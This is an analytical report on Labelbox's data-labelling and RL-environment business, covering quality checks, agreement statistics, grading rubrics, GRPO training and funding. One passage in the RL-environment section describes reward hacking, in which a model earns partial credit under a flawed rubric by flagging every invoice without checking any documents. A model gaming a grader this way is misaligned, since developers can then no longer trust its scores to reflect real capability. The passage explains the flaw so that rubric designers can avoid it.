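A benchmark is an item with a known answer that Labelbox mixes in with ordinary tasks. According to Labelbox's *Benchmark*, the first five items in a rater's queue are benchmarks, and each later item has a 10% chance of being one. A rater who judges 100 appliance comparisons would see 14 or 15 benchmarks on average. Benchmarks are the cheapest check because they duplicate the least work (Labelbox, 2019), but they give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. A rater who gets 13 of 14 right scores 93%, but the 95% confidence interval for true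 accuracy runs from 66% to nearly 100%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* describes the same problem when experts inspect small samples. Raters can also learn from the public documentation that the first five items are benchmarks and take extra care over them.

For consensus, several raters judge the same item and Labelbox measures how far they agree. Using three raters for every comparison would turn the order into 30,000 judgments, so a buyer may prefer to use consensus on only part of the data. According to Labelbox, reviewers can overrule the winning answer or make it a benchmark for later raters. Creating benchmarks this way is useful for preferences, which have no known answers at the start. But if the raters shared a mistake that the reviewer missed, later raters would lose marks for getting the item right.

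In multi-step review, other people check the work before Labelbox accepts it. In the double-entry version, two raters do the same task separately, software compares their answers, and an expert settles any differences or returns the task with feedback. Suppose each rater chooses the wrong response in 10% of pairwise comparisons. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of items, which go to the expert, and will both be wrong on only 1%. But they may both be wrong on the same 10% if they misread the same instruction, and none of those errors will reach the expert. Labelbox also has senior raters make random spot checks, which could catch some of these shared errors.

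Labelbox automates some review of written work with a language model trained on answers that experts have verified. The model scores how closely a rater's explanation matches the meaning of a reference answer, and people review the explanations with low scores. This saves time, but similarity is an imperfect test of correctness. An explanation that gets the vacuum's price wrong may still match the reference closely enough to pass, while one that gives a better reason than the reference may score low. Human reviewers can correct the low score, but the wrong price will go unnoticed unless another check catches it.

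Labelbox combines accuracy, consistency and other records into a "trust score" for each rater, using a formula it doesn't publish. Raters with high scores may get more important tasks, while those with low scores may get extra training or supervision.

### What agreement can measure

Raters sometimes agree by luck, so Labelbox favors Krippendorff's alpha, which compares their disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

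α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two raters judge ten pairs of vacuum recommendations. They both choose A five times, both choose B three times, and disagree twice. The observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. They cast 12 votes for A and 8 for B, so the chance that two of those 20 votes drawn at random would differ is (2 × 12 × 8)/(20 × 19), or 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.505, which is about 0.60.

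*Inside the data factory* calls an alpha of at least 0.80 satisfactory and anything below 0.67 poor. It also calls simple agreement above 75–80% generally good, and these raters agreed 80% of the time. The same ten judgments could therefore pass or fail depending on which measure the contract uses.

The difference between percent agreement and alpha grows when most answers are the same. If two raters both chose A nine times and split once, they would agree 90% of the time, but alpha would be zero. With only one vote for B, there is almost no evidence that they can tell when B is better.

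A high alpha doesn't prove that the answers are right. If both raters always choose the longer recommendation, which is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, alpha is a perfect 1. But if the shorter recommendation was better in four of the ten pairs, both raters were right only 60% of the time. Labelbox recognizes this problem and recommends expert review to look for systematic bias, which works if the experts don't share the raters' preference for long answers.

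Careful raters can also get a low alpha. If 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair and 30% prefer the other, with A and B equally popular overall, two honest raters will disagree 42% of the time. The disagreement expected by chance is 50%, so alpha will average about 0.16. For alpha to reach 0.80, about 95% of people would have to prefer the same answer in each pair.

Labelbox mostly attributes low agreement among raters to poor instructions, training or management. More training can raise agreement by teaching raters to apply the developer's rules, which is sensible if the developer wants to enforce a policy, such as one on prices above the customer's budget. But if the developer wants to know what customers like, training raters to agree removes the information it ordered.

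### The quality guarantee

Sharma told Cerebral Valley in 2024 that customers pay only if the data meets the quality thresholds they set. That September, *Inside the data factory* tied payment to agreed standards for quality, throughput and efficiency. *Labeling services* promises that Labelbox will redo, for free, any labels that don't meet the customer's standards. The page mentions Alignerr Connect, so this version dates from November 2024 or later.

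Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons fail. Under the payment promise, the buyer would pay for 9,000. Under the redo promise, it might pay for all 10,000 and wait for replacements, with no stated right to a refund if those fail too. The promises are compatible if Labelbox redoes the work before charging for it, but the payment promise gives the buyer more protection. Both promises depend on who measures quality and how. If the contract requires only a high alpha, the buyer could pay for consistent mistakes.

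### How directly buyers can reach the raters

Labelbox also promises "direct access" to its labeling teams, which Sharma said was "crucial for creating the edge in AI right now". Yet its documentation describes privacy settings that hide some information about each side from the other. Raters can't see the customer's name, users or email addresses, or the project's name, description and tags. Customers can't see the names or email addresses of raters from outsourcing firms, and the performance dashboard replaces email addresses on both sides with codes.

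Buyers can still see the work and communicate with raters, whose identities are masked. A buyer can comment on a vacuum comparison, follow a rater's performance by code, and answer questions in real time, which is enough to correct a misunderstanding. But a buyer who knows a rater only by a code can't independently check the rater's degree, so it has to trust Labelbox's screening or use Alignerr Connect to see more of the rater's record.

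Masking makes sense for labs that don't want raters to know whose unreleased model they are judging, although the content of a task could still reveal the lab. Labelbox also requires outsourcing firms to control entry to their offices, keep desks clear and ban mobile phones where people work. Alignerr advertises remote work, and a clean-desk rule is much harder to enforce in somebody's home than in a supervised office.

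## What Labelbox means by a "data factory", and how well the description fits

Labelbox began calling itself a data factory in 2024, meaning a production process in which software passes work between AI models and raters until the data is finished. Labelbox's *Delivering frontier data for AGI and beyond* compares this to "modern factories" because the customer can set up a series of steps and change them. For the shopping assistant, one model might write the answers, a rater might compare them, and another model might pick out doubtful cases for an expert.

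Labelbox also uses the term for an operation that a customer can own. Sharma told Cerebral Valley that Labelbox was "essentially a data factory", but he also said that customers' labeling managers make sure "the data factory" produces the right labels at the right price. According to Labelbox's *The most complete data labeling platform*, a customer can build its own data factory on the software or have Labelbox manage the raters and the platform. A customer can also hire experts through Alignerr Connect to staff its own operation.

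| What the buyer pays for | Who finds the raters | Who runs the work | Can the buyer see and change unfinished work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software subscription | Buyer | Buyer | Yes |
| Staffing marketplace | Supplier | Buyer | Yes, in its own tools |
| Finished files | Supplier | Supplier | Barely or not at all |
| Data factory | Either | Either | Yes |

Sharma mostly contrasted Labelbox with suppliers who send a finished spreadsheet and leave the customer to check it. He said Labelbox was "not a black box service". But the definition is so broad that it fits almost anything Labelbox sold at the time. When a customer runs the software with its own staff, the customer is operating the factory and Labelbox has only supplied the software.

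### The argument for a data factory

Labelbox argues that labs have used most of the good existing data, so people have to make more. Quality in generative AI is partly a matter of judgment, so the lab has to see the work and correct it along the way. A supplier with both software and raters should therefore serve a lab better than one with only software or only raters.

The claim about existing data has some outside support. The research group Epoch AI forecasts that high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2032, according to the Chinese-language news report *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026). In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) add that developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. SemiAnalysis estimates that each frontier lab spends about $1 billion a year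 on human data.

But software can also produce new data when old data runs short. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that automatically turned 450,000 proposed code changes from the site GitHub into 21,336 programming tasks. Its software kept a task only if at least one test failed before the known fix and passed afterwards, and the fix broke nothing else. A model can then train on the task using the tests to check its answers, so no rater has to judge them. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

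People still wrote the code, the fixes and the tests, although nobody hired them as raters. No test suite can check whether a vacuum recommendation is good. Alex Ratner, chief executive of the data company Snorkel AI, told Reuters that for the foreseeable future, all the data that labs use will involve people and will also need synthetic or automated methods. He is probably right, although he sells that mixture, as does Labelbox under the name "Hybrid Data". Labs still need experts to define good work, but they need fewer expert hours for each example. That favors a supplier with good automation over a staffing agency, as long as the supplier doesn't charge by the hour.

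The point about judgment is sound for advice, style and images, but weaker for code that a test can check. It can also be an argument against outside suppliers, since a lab that has to watch raters closely may do better to employ them. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and already has a private platform, Feather, for contractors' work, and that xAI has advertised for its own "AI tutors" since it launched. They expect OpenAI to get more data for the same money once it stops paying suppliers' margins.

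Suppliers can reply that demand is uneven. A lab may need forty tax accountants for six weeks and none after that, and Labelbox can find them faster than the lab's recruiters could. This is a good reason to use an outside network, but not necessarily an outside data factory, because a lab with its own platform needs only the accountants.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that a customer who needs both software and raters should buy them from one company. Labelbox can probably fix a confusing instruction faster when it controls both the software and the people using it. But no independent comparison of suppliers measures this advantage, and Labelbox relies on testimonials from unnamed customers, including one who credits it with "the best performance of any group" on coding and agent projects. Anthropic seems to prefer having many suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe that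 it buys from more than a dozen makers of RL environments, partly to lower prices, and requires them to use particular software frameworks. A supplier's own platform is worth less to a buyer that makes its suppliers use the same frameworks.

A lab could test the claim by ordering the same 1,000 comparisons from three suppliers, training a copy of the same model on each set, and comparing the copies on tasks that none of the suppliers wrote. Some labs may well do this, but they have little reason to publish results that would help their competitors choose a supplier.

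### Scale, cost and customers

Labelbox supports its description with large numbers, including 50 million annotations a month "across its customers". That figure may include labels that customers' own staff made with the software. It is also unclear what Labelbox counts as an annotation. When a rater ranks ten replies, it could count one annotation, ten, or the 45 pairwise comparisons that the ranking implies. Checking the figure would require a definition of "annotation", separate counts for Labelbox's raters and everyone else's, and the share of annotations that passed review.

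Labelbox also promises quality and throughput "at half the cost", but doesn't say what cost it is using as the baseline. A fair test would use the same task and the same acceptance standard, and would include the buyer's own expenses. Suppose a competitor charges $4 per comparison and Labelbox charges $2. If the buyer spends another $1 checking each comparison, the total falls by 40%, from $5 to $3. If Labelbox's data needed less checking, the saving could be more than half.

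In February 2026, Labelbox claimed over 80% of leading US labs as customers, according to TechIntelPro's *Labelbox Acquires Upcraft to Scale AI Expert Network with AI Agents*. It now claims over 90% in *Where AI learns to do real work*. There are few leading US labs, and if Labelbox counts ten or fewer, "over 90%" must mean all of them. The claim is believable because labs buy from many suppliers, but a lab that ordered one small dataset counts as much as one that spends $50 million a year. A list of the labs, with even a rough range of spending, would show how much business the figure represents.

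Other totals are hard to reconcile. Labelbox reported more than 400 customers in October 2026, but its sales page for RL environments, *Environments for post-training, at scale*, listed "250+" in December. The same page puts Alignerr at over 4 million "knowledge workers", up from 1 million "domain experts" in February. The recruiting software from Upcraft may have contributed to the increase, but the switch from "domain experts" to "knowledge workers" suggests that Labelbox may also be counting a wider group.

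### How an RL environment produces a reward

In 2024, the data factory mainly made demonstrations, preferences and evaluations. An RL environment is a different product because the model produces its own attempts and the supplier provides the means to score them. Labelbox illustrates this with an accounts payable job.

Suppose an appliance retailer ordered 100 vacuum cleaners at $120 each, but the supplier's invoice charges $130 each. A model's task is to process the invoice in a simulated setting with copies of the retailer's accounting program, inbox and spreadsheets. It can open documents and make payments there without moving real money. An expert writes a rubric, a list of what a good result includes, and a grader applies it to what the model did. The grader can be a program that checks the accounts for a duplicate payment, or a language model that judges whether an email to the supplier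 is clear.

The rubric might give 0.4 for comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery receipt, 0.4 for flagging the wrong price, and 0.2 for not paying twice. A model that does all three gets a reward of 1.0. One that compares the documents but misses the extra $10 gets 0.6, and one that pays immediately, but only once, gets 0.2.

Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Labelbox has used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If four attempts score 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, their average is 0.6. Training reinforces the model's choices in the best attempt, which is 0.4 above average, and discourages those in the worst, which is 0.4 below. The two average attempts have no effect.

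A model trained with a flawed rubric can learn the wrong behavior. Here, a model that flagged every invoice and paid none would earn 0.6 without comparing any documents. The environment therefore also needs correct invoices, and the grader has to penalize false alarms. Labelbox warned in July 2026 that models learn "shortcuts instead of real capabilities" when a supplier gets the tasks or the checks wrong.

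Difficulty matters too, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Developers often measure difficulty with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt at a task passes independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of passing on one attempt | pass@5 | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
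|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 95% | Nearly 100% | 34% |

If the grader gives only pass or fail, a task that the model passes 1% of the time usually wastes all eight attempts. Partial credit helps because failed attempts can then earn different rewards. The customer sets a pass@k target, and Labelbox adjusts the tasks to meet it, for example by adding partial deliveries to make the invoice task harder. Once training has raised a task's pass rate from 50% to 95%, the lab needs harder tasks, which creates more demand for the companies that sell them.

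A supplier has to measure difficulty task by task, because an average can hide tasks that are far too hard. In Labelbox's *Managed AI agents for every team*, the model Inkling 2 Small solved 44.9% of 118 business tasks on the first try. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, it would have solved about 95% of them within five tries, but it solved only 58.5%. Some tasks must have been easy for it and others close to impossible.

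### Horizon and Recursion

Labelbox sells its environments to frontier labs under the name Horizon. They cover work such as programming, cybersecurity, voice calls and using office software. One part, WorldSim, simulates a company's systems, including its email, chat and customer records. Labelbox also still sells preference data through Horizon, which now includes comparisons of long sequences of actions by AI agents as well as comparisons of answers.

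Labelbox tested Horizon's data on a model it chose, Inkling 2 Small. After training on Labelbox's science and engineering tasks, the model solved 21.5% of other such tasks on the first try, up from 5.2%. This is better evidence than Labelbox's customer cases because it compares a model before and after training. But Labelbox ran the test itself and didn't include a competitor's data. If Labelbox produced the test tasks the same way as the training tasks, the model may also have learned something about how Labelbox writes questions.

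People do a different share of the work for a training environment than for an order of preference data. Experts describe the job and write the grading criteria, engineers build the software, and one rubric can grade thousands of attempts. The environment also lasts longer. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and that a lab buys it once and reuses it for later models. An environment is therefore more like a machine that the lab installs in its own factory than a batch of goods it buys from another factory.

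Labelbox began to emphasize people more in its marketing in the second half of 2026. In July, it advertised "software generated RL environments at scale". By December, it had dropped that phrase from the same page and added the heading "Built with experts, calibrated for learning". Perhaps labs distrusted environments that sounded automatic. Expert judgment is an important part of Horizon in both versions, so "data factory" fits it reasonably well if "data" includes tasks and graders.

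The "data factory" description fits Recursion badly. Labelbox's *Introducing Recursion* (2026) presented it in June as a platform for enterprises to train specialist models. By the autumn, Labelbox was selling it mainly as a set of ready-made agents that work inside programs such as Salesforce and Slack. The customer describes a job and writes a rubric. Agents do the work, and a separate AI grader sends it back until it meets every criterion. Recursion can then turn the graded runs into environments and use them to train a cheaper specialist model, although this last step is still in early access.

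The data in this process comes from the agents' own work, and the human judgment comes from the customer's rubric, so the process doesn't need Alignerr's raters. Recursion is closer to Labelbox's original software business, with the same kind of customer and a similar cycle of running a model, finding its mistakes and retraining it. A grader does much of what human labelers used to do.

The results for Recursion are promising but incomplete. At the launch, a tuned Qwen model with 35 billion parameters passed finance tasks on the first attempt 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a Qwen model with 397 billion. The larger model had a slightly higher average reward, 0.25 against 0.23. It may have earned more partial credit without reaching the pass mark, so which model did better may depend on where Labelbox set that mark. Labelbox also left out the small model's score before tuning, so it's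 unclear how much the tuning helped. In the later test on 118 business tasks, which included a baseline, tuning raised first-try success from 44.9% to 55.1%.

### The Series E and a second data factory

On 14 October 2026, Labelbox announced a Series E round of more than $100 million, led by Infinitum Partners, a Florida hedge fund. The total combines equity with a credit facility, according to Bipsiq's *Labelbox Raises Over $100 Million in Series E Funding* (2026). Labelbox, which will have to repay anything it borrows, hasn't disclosed how much of the total is credit. Clay's *How Much Did Labelbox Raise?* (2026) gives a valuation of over $1 billion for the January 2022 round. If that is right, Labelbox's value rose by less than a quarter in almost five years, to $1.25 billion before the new money, during a boom in spending on AI.

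Labelbox used the announcement to change how it described itself. In February it had called itself a "data factory" offering software, managed services and an expert network. In October, Labelbox (2026) called itself an AI platform "powering reinforcement learning for frontier models and managed agents for enterprises". Its company history now has three chapters, on software, environments and agents, but none on the managed human data services that brought it to the labs. One likely reason is that investors tend to value technology companies more highly than suppliers of labor. Four weeks later, however, Labelbox (2026) again called itself "the leading data factory" in a press release about a partnership with Wipro, an Indian IT company whose venture arm had joined the Series E.

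By then, Snorkel AI was using the term too. On 22 September, it announced that it had raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation "to Scale the Data Factory for Frontier AI" (Snorkel AI, 2026). Researchers from Stanford's AI lab founded Snorkel in 2019. Like Labelbox, it started with software, but its product used statistical methods to automate much of the labeling, whereas Labelbox's gave people better tools to do it. Snorkel switched to selling finished datasets in 2025, and it now also supplies reinforcement learning tasks, rubrics and simulated settings, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

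Snorkel's factory works much like Horizon. Tens of thousands of experts design scenarios and rubrics, and AI models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026). Ratner says Snorkel charges for the data rather than for hours of labor, which lets it pay experts more and keep a healthy margin. Two companies with different technology have arrived at nearly the same product and the same name for it. This supports Labelbox's view that labs want finished data from a supplier with good software. It also means that the term "data factory" no longer distinguishes Labelbox from its competitors, which Sharma had hoped its mix of tools and labor would do.

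Snorkel moved about two years later than Labelbox but seems to have gained more from it. Its annualized revenue reached $375 million in September 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Before its new funding, investors valued Snorkel at roughly 8.4 times that annualized revenue. At the same ratio, Labelbox's $1.25 billion valuation would correspond to about $150 million in annual revenue. This estimate is rough because investors pay more for faster growth. If they expected Labelbox to grow more slowly than Snorkel, its revenue could be considerably higher.
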